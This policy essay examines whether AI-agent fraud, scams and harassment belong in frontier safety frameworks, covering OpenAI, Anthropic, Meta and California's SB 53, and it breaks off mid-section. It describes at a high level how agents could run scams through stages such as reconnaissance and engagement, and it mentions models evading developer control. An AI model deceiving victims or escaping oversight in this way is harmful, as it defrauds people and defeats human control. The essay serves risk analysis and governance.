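# Whether Fraud, Scams and Harassment by AI Agents Belong in Frontier Misuse Threat Models

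## What frontier misuse threat models cover, and the harms in question

Before the companies that build the most capable AI models release a new one, they test it for a short list of severe dangers. Most of them publish the list in a frontier safety framework, which also sets rules for what they must do when a model reaches a set capability. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks in late 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve developers had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The choice of dangers matters well beyond these companies because the frameworks, which began as voluntary promises, served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s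 RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI.

A frontier misuse threat model describes who might misuse a highly capable AI model, by what steps, and with what severe result. Most of these threat models deal with weapons that could kill large numbers of people and with cyberattacks, the two dangers that GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also singles out. The dispute is over whether they should also cover fraud, impersonation and harassment, now that AI agents might carry these out in volume. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as messaging, browsing or payments.

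### From a threat model to a test

Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where a model would help bring it about. They can also start with what a model can do and ask how someone might abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the leading developers' industry body, recommends doing both. The result is a scenario with an actor, a series of steps, a capability that the model would have to supply, and an outcome. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft also looks for technical bottlenecks, the points where the actor would otherwise get stuck. Testers can then measure whether a model helps at those points, and if it plainly cannot, Microsoft can rule the scenario out early.

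One entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. Testers can work out from this roughly what to look for. According to METR, Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by running trials of how much it helped novices and measuring how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

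A model that does well enough on such tests crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers further testing, safeguards or a halt. For the weapons entry, Anthropic commits to maintain filters for dangerous exchanges, exempt only trusted users, pay outsiders who find holes in the filters, and protect the model from theft. The developer must then also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

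OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had become the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was by then already rewriting the framework that sets these thresholds. OpenAI's new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%. So the lists of covered harms can change, and including a harm can be expensive for the developer.

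The choice of actor also affects the test. Microsoft wants its testers to draw out a model's abilities using resources similar to those of the actors in the threat model, so a test built around a well-funded weapons programme would be quite different from one built around a lone swindler.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift and marginal risk both measure a model's contribution and are easy to confuse. Uplift is what an offender can do with AI beyond what they could do without it. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing one model adds, given the models and tools already available.

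Suppose a man who speaks only English runs a fake investment scheme, and a new model lets him hold convincing conversations in a dozen languages. The uplift is large, because without AI he could not have approached most of his victims. But suppose he could already do this equally well with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so that its developer cannot monitor or withdraw its use. Then the new release barely changes what he can do, and its marginal risk is close to nil.

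Developers disagree on which comparison to make. For weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Microsoft also considers what a model adds to the tools available today, including open-weight models, which it calls "marginal capability uplift". The same model could look dangerous on the first comparison and harmless on the second. The second comparison can also miss what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which successive releases each add a little risk but together add a lot.

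### Fraud, scams, impersonation and harassment

In English law, a person commits fraud under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to gain by it, to cause someone else a loss or to expose them to the risk of one. Because the offence depends on intention, an attempt counts even when the victim sees through it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, based their work on this definition in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026).

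"Scam" is the everyday word for a fraud that works by persuading the victim to do something. In a romance scam, the offender builds a false intimate relationship before taking money, often through a fake investment. Romance fraud costs £106 million a year, according to recent British figures that Mai and colleagues cite.

Impersonation means posing as a real person or organisation, usually for some further purpose. In a CEO scam, for instance, the offender poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer funds or give up sensitive information. The average loss from these scams in Britain is over £10,000. Identity theft goes further because the offender acquires someone's personal data and uses it to get money or services in that person's name.

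Harassment consists of repeated or coordinated hostile acts against a chosen person, including threats, exposure of private data and defamation. Unlike a fraudster, the harasser need not gain anything, and may want only to make the victim suffer or fall silent. Harassment belongs in the same discussion as fraud and scams because it can draw on the same abilities, such as research on a named person, false identities and persistent messaging. But most of the harm it does will not show up in measures of money lost.

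In agent-run fraud, AI agents carry out most of the contact with victims. A fraudster who sends a letter himself is running an AI-assisted operation, even if a chatbot wrote every word. Mai and colleagues graded models' answers on a six-point scale that helps to distinguish the two. A level-four answer gives the offender material ready for immediate use. A level-five answer supplies a tool that can carry out tasks under human oversight, and a level-six answer supplies one that needs hardly any human direction. Agent-run fraud begins somewhere around level five, though real operations will often be mixed, with agents handling the early conversation and people stepping in when money is about to move.

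### The six stages of a fraud

The Institute's researchers divide a fraud into six stages: planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling.

The first three take place before anyone contacts the victim. In planning, the offender chooses a type of fraud, a kind of victim and the tools to use, and an agent could organise this much as it would any other project. Reconnaissance means learning about the targets, whether a single employee or a whole group. An agent could read and sort public information about far more people than a human offender would bother with. Falsification means creating a false identity, profile, website or document. An agent could produce much of this material and, perhaps more usefully, keep the pieces consistent with one another.

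Whether a scam counts as "agent-run" depends on whether an agent handles the engagement stage, which covers the first contact, the building of rapport, and the deception that gets the victim to hand over money or information. In a romance scam this can take months of daily messages, which is a lot of work for a human gang. An agent could in principle hold the entire conversation, keep track of what the victim has confided, and judge when to ask for money.

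Evasion happens throughout the other stages. The offender works out what sets off alerts, tries to look legitimate and drops methods that have failed. An agent could do part of this by learning from its own setbacks. Scaling, in the Institute's list, means using more channels to reach more people. A gang with a working agent can hold more conversations by running more copies of it instead of hiring people, which is why so much of the argument over agent-run fraud concerns cost. The list has no separate stage for collecting and moving the proceeds. Offenders still need accounts that will accept the money, and it is not obvious that agents help much with that stage.

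Mai and colleagues turned these stages into a test, much as developers do with weapons scenarios. They wrote scenarios for romance scams, CEO scams and identity theft, with a version of each for three kinds of offender: one working alone without technical skills, one working alone with them, and an organised group. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The researchers then gave twelve fixed prompts, two for each stage, to fourteen models, most of which gave little usable help. The exercise shows that fraud has an actor, steps and a capability that testers can measure, as a threat model requires. The researchers did not set a score at which a developer should hold a model back, which would require first deciding how much fraud is severe. They also tested only text answers, so the work applies more directly to AI-assisted fraud than to agents that write to victims themselves.

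### Where developers deal with fraud now

Developers also have a usage policy, which says what customers may do with a model. This policy binds users, and the developer enforces it largely after release by watching for abuse and closing accounts, whereas a frontier safety framework binds the developer and can delay or stop a release. The two overlap in places; Anthropic, for example, lists quick action on breaches of its usage policy among the likely safeguards against weapons misuse. But if an offence appears only in the usage policy, the framework does not require the developer to test for it before release and sets no threshold at which the developer must stop. Enforcing a usage policy also depends on seeing what customers do. A single friendly message from a scammer looks like any other, so catching fraud often requires account-level detection, which means finding misuse from patterns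 across many conversations, accounts and payments. The developer sees none of this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

AI developers mostly address fraud in their usage policies rather than their frontier safety frameworks. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eleven name chemical or biological weapons, nearly all name cyberattacks, and many include some form of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. None lists fraud as a category. Anthropic refers concerns short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Microsoft handles risks that do not threaten national security or public safety at scale through its general AI governance programme. Some frameworks still touch on fraud. Microsoft rates a model as "medium" for cyber risk, and so fit to deploy under its ordinary rules, if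 it partly automates the preparation of low-level phishing or social engineering "but not execution". The next level covers highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, so an agent that conducts the whole deception itself exceeds the medium description but falls short of the next. OpenAI includes autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion or theft if a human did it, but under loss of control, which is a poor fit for agents following a criminal's instructions.

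### The three positions

The first position is that frontier threat models should stay limited to catastrophic harms, roughly those that are severe, fast and hard to reverse, and that usage policies, banks and the police should deal with the rest. The second is that fraud and harassment should become a domain of their own, with thresholds and tests before release. The third is to cover them under harmful manipulation, the risk category for models misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, or to place them in a lower tier with lighter duties.

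Some of this disagreement is about what a framework is for, which no experiment will settle. But much of it depends on four factual questions. Do AI agents deceive victims better than human scammers do? What does an agent-run scam cost, and does it need a frontier model? Who can detect one, and how soon? And do many small losses amount to severe harm, when OpenAI's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident?

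## The case for keeping frontier threat models to catastrophic harms

Developers can leave fraud out of their frameworks and still consider it a serious problem. In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that its wider safety work deals with many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar for the framework so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Frontier Model Forum similarly reasons that developers already have risk management policies for a broad range of problems, and that the frameworks add scrutiny for the few risks those policies may not handle adequately. People who take this view want to reserve the power to stop a release for irreparable harms.

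### The Forum's four features, applied to fraud

The Forum considers frameworks "especially valuable" for risks with four features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. It recommends judging newly identified risks by the same features, so they can be applied to agent-run fraud too.

Heightened marginal risk means that a model offers more than existing tools, such as search engines, already do. The Forum's example is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. Fraud has no comparable knowledge barrier. Gangs already run romance scams with ordinary staff, and a defender of the narrow view would say that an agent mostly replaces the staff's labour, which an open-weight model might do just as well. But labour limits the scale of romance scams. If an agent lets a scammer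 hold ten thousand conversations at once instead of ten, he can do something he could not do before, even without new knowledge.

The Forum's criterion for severity and scale refers to severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. A single scam falls far short of this, and the large total losses come from many unconnected offenders. The Forum does not require the damage to come from one incident, so these losses could be added together. But even a very large total would not be enough, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that model would add to the losses.

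The third feature, credibility, requires a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if it is an unlikely one. Past scams provide plenty of evidence about how fraud works, whereas developers have only limited evidence about how AI could lead to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. But fraud lacks a credible last step from many ordinary losses to extreme harm. Agents could conceivably impersonate bank customers so well that banks have to stop serving people remotely. However, the Forum cautions developers against "becoming overly speculative", and this scenario is probably too speculative without evidence.

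Fraud fits the velocity and irreversibility feature least well. The Forum is concerned with harms that happen all at once or cannot be reversed, typically with too little warning for a developer to respond. A romance scam can take months, and some victims will complain long before the losses reach a national scale. Although an individual victim may never get the money back, this feature concerns how long a developer has to act between the first victims and the hundred-thousandth. A developer that hosts its own model should usually have some time to do so.

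Of the Forum's four features, fraud fits marginal risk fairly well, arguably fits scale, and fits the other two poorly.

### How OpenAI listed persuasion and then dropped it

One leading developer did once track something close to fraud. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. It placed its tests for deception and social engineering in the same category. The company graded persuasion by the quality of human persuasion that a model could reproduce at almost no cost:

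- **Low:** as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country.
- **Critical:** able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The 2023 framework placed scams at the medium level. OpenAI expected a medium model to significantly help "typical scams or spear phishers" (people who send fraudulent messages tailored to one target), and compared its effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". That comes close to describing agent-run fraud. But OpenAI could deploy any model that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The framework therefore required OpenAI to measure and publicly grade a model's ability to help with ordinary fraud, but that ability would not have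 delayed the model's release.

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Under version 2 of the framework, it tracks a risk only if the risk meets all five criteria. The table lists each criterion and how well agent-run fraud appears to meet it.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Agent-run fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Clear for ordinary losses, unclear for severe harm as OpenAI defines it |
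| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly met: Mai and colleagues graded models' help with fraud, but a grade does not convert into an amount of harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, even with losses added together |
| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that kind of offender, using the tools of 2021 | Likely met if agents make long scams much cheaper |
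| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Mostly unmet, because losses build up and others can step in |

AI fraud can count as "net new" even though fraud is an old crime, because the criterion covers changes in cost and scale and uses a 2021 baseline, before scammers had capable chatbots. The case for excluding it therefore has to rest on how severe the harm is and whether it can be remedied.

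OpenAI wrote that its framework concerns risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not go through the criteria one by one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's reference to severe harm suggests that severity mattered at least as much.

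OpenAI moved persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to other policies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The framework itself adds that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and cites OpenAI's support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

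Most of these measures are about politics. A ban on political campaigning does nothing about romance scams, and labels showing an image's origin do little for someone who receives only text messages. Of the measures OpenAI named, misuse investigations are the most likely to catch agent-run fraud. OpenAI removed the social engineering tests from the framework along with the persuasion category they belonged to, without discussing fraud separately. Social engineering still appears in a research category called long-range autonomy, but only as a step towards a different catastrophe. That category covers models that can carry out something like a major cyberattack unaided, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed".

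### The rules in December 2026

The April 2025 criteria and categories still appear to be in force. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers the same three tracked categories as before: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had promised in August to "evolve" the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in late September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer practices as still in preparation. But the changes announced in August concern the monitoring, alignment and security of OpenAI's own models, so they don't suggest that persuasion or fraud will return to the framework.

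OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework does include harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and gives no capability levels that would trigger safeguards. Its description of the category mentions influence operations and election interference, but not fraud.

Anthropic draws its boundary in much the same place as OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is limited to catastrophic risks, so ordinary fraud falls under its usage policy and would enter the scaling policy only if someone could show that it leads to a catastrophe. Most of the public argument has been about OpenAI because, unlike Anthropic, it tracked persuasion and then stopped.

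### Scarce effort

Each category that OpenAI tracks takes a lot of work. The company has to maintain a threat model and build tests based on it. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best available tools, to estimate what a determined offender could get out of it. Automated tests come first, and the company may add expert reviews or laboratory studies. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI repeats this process for new frontier models, which it says it now releases more often than ever.

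A single risk category can take up a lot of a developer's time and resources, as cybersecurity did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It rebuilt the security of its research environments at what it called "great cost", and by mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to them. People in that position would understandably not want to design tests for romance scams as well.

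Still, effort spent on fraud would not all come from work on catastrophic harms. Virologists would not be working on scams anyway, and a short set of fixed prompts, like the one Mai and colleagues used, takes much less effort than a laboratory study. The scarce people are probably those who review everything, such as the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Their limited time is a good argument against giving fraud a full category with in-depth studies and its own safeguard reports, but a much weaker argument against an automated test whose results reach senior staff only when something changes.

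### Diluted thresholds

A threshold can stop a release only if the company takes it seriously when a model crosses it. Suppose a developer set a fraud threshold at the ability to hold a convincing conversation with a victim. Every leading model would presumably cross it. The developer will not stop releasing models, so it would adopt a standard set of safeguards and continue. After this happened a few times, staff might come to see crossing any threshold as a formality, including the biological ones.

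In 2025 OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" levels from the framework because, it said, they played no operational part in its preparedness work. Mowshowitz regretted the change because the levels had helped outsiders compare models, but he agreed that any decent model would by then score at least medium, the level at which typical scams had been placed. The episode supports the worry about dilution, since the lower levels had stopped doing much. It also suggests a limit to that worry, since there is no sign that the lower levels made OpenAI take the higher ones less seriously.

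*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, cites an unnamed AI safety researcher who thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He found the risk hard to test before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The article also mentions research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The same skill could also lead people towards false beliefs, so a threshold set on it would catch both helpful and harmful uses.

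This applies less to fraud than to persuasion in general. People disagree about when political persuasion becomes manipulation, but hardly anyone defends taking someone's savings under a false name. The Forum observes that the risks in frameworks tend to be ones that different jurisdictions already recognise, which is arguably true of fraud too. Many biological skills also have good uses, yet developers set thresholds for them by describing a harmful task in some detail. A fraud threshold could do the same, for example by requiring that an agent run a whole scam with hardly any human direction, which fewer models would be able to do. A developer would still struggle to design the safeguard, because pathogens are easier to filter for than insincere affection.

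### Existing institutions and the chance to correct course

An AI developer's decision matters far more when nobody else can stop the harm. Banks can delay a suspicious payment, police can investigate, and telephone and social media companies can close accounts. A scammer has to get past several of these organisations, most of which have no connection with the developer. By contrast, OpenAI's critical level for biology involves a new biological agent that could kill millions, with "few available societal safeguards".

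Banks and police can also act against a scam whichever model the scammer used, which no release threshold can do. If OpenAI held back a model over fraud, a gang could turn to a competitor's model or an open-weight one, but its victims would still have to send the money through a bank or some other payment service. This is a serious reason for anyone with a fixed anti-fraud budget to spend it on payment safeguards.

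These institutions do not have fraud under control. Romance fraud still costs British victims a great deal, even though human scammers conduct most of the conversations. A bank that can review a thousand suspicious payments a day may not cope with fifty thousand. So the argument depends on how quickly agents would increase the number of attempts and whether banks can use AI to keep up.

A similar argument is that developers can respond to scams after releasing a model, but cannot undo the release of a pathogen. A developer that finds scammers on its service can close their accounts, adjust the model and look for others who behave the same way. It can also learn things that no laboratory test would have revealed. OpenAI writes that many of the risks of harmful manipulation are "best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release.

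Relying on investigators to catch fraud after a model's release works only if they look for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company protects models after release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for users involved in cyber misuse, biological misuse or the illicit copying of models, and for cases where a model itself misbehaves. Fraud is not on that list. OpenAI may well pursue scammers through a separate team, as its 2025 promise to keep investigating misuse would suggest. But if later detection is the main reason for leaving fraud out of testing before release, it would be better to include fraud in these searches.

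The argument also fails for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone, even if each scam is slow. OpenAI's framework already counts releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Someone could consistently hold that fraud testing is needed before an open release but not before a hosted one.

### Critics of the 2025 change

Mowshowitz objects most strongly to OpenAI's decision not to make persuasion even a research category. OpenAI created these categories for capabilities, such as nuclear ones, that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria, and it commits to studying them further. A defender can reply that even research takes effort, and that OpenAI does not see a route from persuasion to severe harm. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Failing the five criteria cannot be a reason to exclude persuasion, because research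 categories exist for capabilities that fail them. A research category also does not by itself block a release, so the worry about dilution hardly applies.

He also doubts that persuasion is reversible. He accepts that a framework can reasonably leave out a harm that society can deal with after it starts, but people influenced by a very persuasive model might not want to undo the harm. Romance scams work a little like this, since a victim may defend the scammer against worried relatives. But the relatives and the bank have not been deceived and can still raise the alarm, which seems a sufficient reply for ordinary agent-run fraud. The objection would be strong if a model could convince almost everybody, including the people who are supposed to stop it.

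Mowshowitz concedes that people elsewhere in OpenAI, and society at large, should deal with medium-level persuasion risks such as scams. He disagrees with OpenAI about the high and critical levels, so his argument does not by itself support including ordinary fraud in frontier frameworks.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that the change "ignores context", because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children or those who know little about AI. The reply is that developers use frameworks to rank risks by how many people they could severely hurt, and something can ruin a person's life without meeting that standard. This accurately describes how frameworks operate, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks developers chose the wrong standard. Radsch's point does matter for designing a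 fraud test, since a model that fools few people on average might still fool a large share of vulnerable people.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, said OpenAI was wrong to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether it was chasing revenue. A defender can answer that rising persuasive ability alone doesn't show severe harm, and that the criteria are public, so anyone can judge them whatever the company's motives. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more reserved, thought OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its own usage rules, and described AI's persuasive power in politics as "still a contested issue". Defenders of the change can agree with most of that, although uncertainty about AI's persuasive power is usually a reason to keep measuring it.

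The hardest objection to answer comes from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. OpenAI can reply that it published general criteria and applied them to every category, which is better than dropping persuasion without a reason. But it adopted the criteria and removed the category in the same document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria led to the removal or were written to fit it. OpenAI could allay this suspicion by saying in advance what evidence would bring persuasion or fraud back.

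### Premises that evidence could overturn

The narrow view rests partly on value judgements that measurement can't settle, such as how many ruined pensioners should count as much as one death, and whether a company should hold back a useful product to prevent crimes by its customers.

Much of the rest of the case can be tested with evidence. The claim that agents add little would be wrong if offenders using a new frontier model deceived many more victims for the same money than offenders using last year's open-weight models. If agent-run scams typically ran for months before the developer noticed, the claim that there is time to correct course would fail too. The argument from existing institutions depends on banks continuing to stop a steady share of fraudulent payments as attempts rise, which bank data could show.

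The arguments from scarcity and dilution also rest on factual claims, though people tend to treat them as matters of judgement. A developer could test both by running an inexpensive fraud evaluation on its next few models, without letting the results delay a release, and publishing the scores and the staff hours it took. The case for leaving fraud out would be much stronger if the work displaced biological testing or if every model got the same high score. If the evaluation took two people one week and scores rose sharply from one model to the next, it would be hard to argue that there was no room for it.

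## The case for making fraud and harassment a domain of their own

The case for a separate domain starts with the fact that criminals already use AI to defraud and threaten people. The amount of human labour they can afford has limited how much of this they can do, and agents would remove most of that limit. Total losses are large, even if many victims lose modest sums. Developers build their tests from their threat models, so a common misuse that is missing from the threat model will probably go untested, and nobody will know before a release how much the new model helps with it.

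The claim about present crime is well supported. The FBI warned in 2024, and Europol in 2025, that criminals were using AI to improve fraud and social engineering. By December 2025 Meta had disrupted syndicates in Southeast Asia that ran romance and investment scams, as well as an AI-assisted fraud built on offers to rehome animals. But these are mostly accounts of people using AI as a tool, and they don't show how much the AI contributed. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the fraud tests described earlier, notes that offenders conceal fraud and that reports don't always specify which models the offenders used. A developer therefore can't tell from present harm how much its next model would add. Supporters of a fraud domain can reasonably reply that the developer could find this out only by testing.

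### Choosing misuses by how common they are

Threat modelling for cyberattacks typically begins with the most severe potential outcomes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), and one way to find them is to study past catastrophes such as NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017. Someone who starts there could easily miss romance scams, which harm one household at a time and have never caused a single catastrophe comparable to NotPetya.

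Mai and colleagues chose their three fraud scenarios for what UK AISI calls "their real-world prevalence and potential impact". They also objected to the usual misuse test, in which a model answers a single prompt, because a real offender makes follow-up requests over many steps. The official bodies have gone little further than asking for someone to measure AI-enabled crime realistically, which is a weaker request than asking a developer to hold back a model.

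Prevalence alone is a poor guide to what belongs in a frontier framework, since spam is extremely common and hardly anyone would delay a release over it. The case for a separate domain is stronger when it rests on what a new model could change. If a model let one person with a laptop commit a crime that now takes a large staff, records of past misuse would not reveal it, but a test before release might. The case is stronger still for open-weight models, whose developers have no user records to learn from.

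### Meta's fraud outcome

None of the twelve frameworks that METR compared has a category for fraud, but one names it as an outcome to prevent. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 listed three outcomes under cybersecurity, the third of which METR quotes as "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams". In the accompanying scenario, an AI system automates a scam from end to end, including grooming the victim and moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market. Meta's example was "pig butchering", a romance scam that leads victims into fake investments.

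A model reached the framework's critical level if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, and the lower levels depended on how much uplift the model gave. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* that the threshold for the cyber outcomes seemed "very high".

In April 2026, Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described as more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework keeps fraud as the third cyber outcome but changes nearly every part of it.

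| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Widespread economic damage | Large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" |
| Crimes | Fraud and scams | Fraud, extortion and scams, with phishing and impersonation among the examples |
| What AI automates | The scam from end to end | Any of several parts, such as choosing victims, messaging, grooming or moving money |
| Comparison | The price of black-market services | The cost or time needed without frontier AI |
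| What triggers safeguards | Significant uplift, or uniquely enabling the scenario | Substantially contributing to the scenario |

Most of these changes broaden the outcome. A model no longer has to run the whole scam, and adding extortion covers some of what harassers do. The harm no longer has to be widespread, though Meta does not quantify "significant". The mention of casualties probably has little effect on fraud, since Meta now uses the same phrase for all three cyber outcomes.

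If Meta finds that deploying a model could substantially contribute to the fraud scenario, it rates the model "high" and does not deploy it until safeguards have brought the risk below that level. Under this written policy, fraud can already delay a release at one large developer.

Meta's criteria for including an outcome are almost the same as those OpenAI adopted when it dropped persuasion, though they omit measurability and define severity more vaguely. Meta does not explain how fraud meets the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. It may think that money sent to a foreign syndicate cannot be recovered, or it may apply the criterion loosely. Two companies with similar criteria have reached different conclusions, so the criteria alone do not settle whether fraud belongs in a framework. Meta also owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers look for victims, and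 this may have made it harder for the company to regard fraud as someone else's problem.

### What Meta tested

Meta's testing rules are less specific for fraud than for hacking. A model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in each category, with ten attempts per challenge, counts as moderate risk or lower. For fraud, experts study how scams currently work and look for the largest bottlenecks. Meta then designs a test, with its own threshold, for each AI ability that could plausibly remove one of them.

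Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* from April 2026 describes the first use of this method. Meta hired Charlemagne Labs, an outside firm, to analyse the costs and operations of the main kinds of scam, including spear phishing and pig butchering. The firm found that AI could help criminals most with tasks other than the conversation, such as automated hacking and automated research on targets. The framework gives two more examples of worrying abilities, which are managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts and moving money through chains of accounts with little human help. Meta thinks the second could matter a great deal, because scam centres can only extract money as fast as their staff can process it. Agents may therefore be useful even after the victim has paid, though the six stages of a fraud can give the opposite impression.

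Even so, the only test in Meta's report designed for fraud tested conversation. An attacking model tried to persuade a simulated victim, which had secret instructions to be sceptical, to do something such as click a link. Charlemagne Labs wrote 852 scenarios covering eight kinds of target and seven kinds of scam. Another model marked the attacker on believability, consistency and the number of turns it kept up the pretence, and the three marks were combined into a score out of 100. Muse Spark scored 57.3, compared with 54.0 for Kimi K2.5, the best of four open-weight models, and 41.2 for DeepSeek V3, the weakest.

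Meta concluded that such a small advantage would not produce the "step change" in criminal operations that its fraud outcome requires. The conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it only modestly. Conversations lasted at most five turns, while a romance scam can last for months. The comparison was also uneven, because Muse Spark faced a newer version of the victim and judge than the open-weight models did, and a length limit cut off half of Kimi's replies. Meta acknowledged that conversation may not be the main thing limiting scams, and said it included the test because nobody else was covering this ability.

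The framework measures uplift by comparing a scam that uses the model with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. But Meta compared Muse Spark with models that anyone can already download, which is closer to measuring marginal risk and doesn't measure uplift as the framework defines it.

Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) used the same benchmark for a stronger model, which scored 5.1. It is very unlikely that the new model was less than a tenth as good at deception. The commercial rivals in the chart scored between 1.2 and 13.7, so the setup or the treatment of refusals had probably changed, but Meta's account of the test doesn't explain the drop. The text also describes a comparison with open-weight models that isn't in the chart. These two scores can't show whether the risk was rising. Meta did find that the new model might reach the high level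 for cybersecurity before safeguards, but its evidence came from hacking tests.

Supporters of a separate domain can take some encouragement from Meta's work, because naming fraud as an outcome led the company to commission an analysis of scam economics and examine how its model behaved as a scammer. Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of requests to act as a social engineer without the safeguards Meta adds around the model, and with 0.4% or less when those safeguards were in place. Supporters can also argue that fraud got so little testing because it was the third item on a list written mainly by and for security specialists.

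The finding about bottlenecks, however, counts against a separate domain. If AI would help scammers most with hacking and reconnaissance, a good share of fraud testing overlaps with cybersecurity testing, and a new domain would duplicate some of it. Long relationships with victims, false accounts and the movement of money overlap least, so a separate domain would have to add tests for them.

### California's definition, condition by condition

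California law now covers fraud by autonomous AI. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, gives the full definition of that term. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer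 or user, or, acting by itself, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "including theft by false pretense".

Theft by false pretense means getting someone to hand over property by lying, which describes most scams. Unlike fraud under the English Act, the crime has to succeed, because only a loss of property or an injury counts towards the total.

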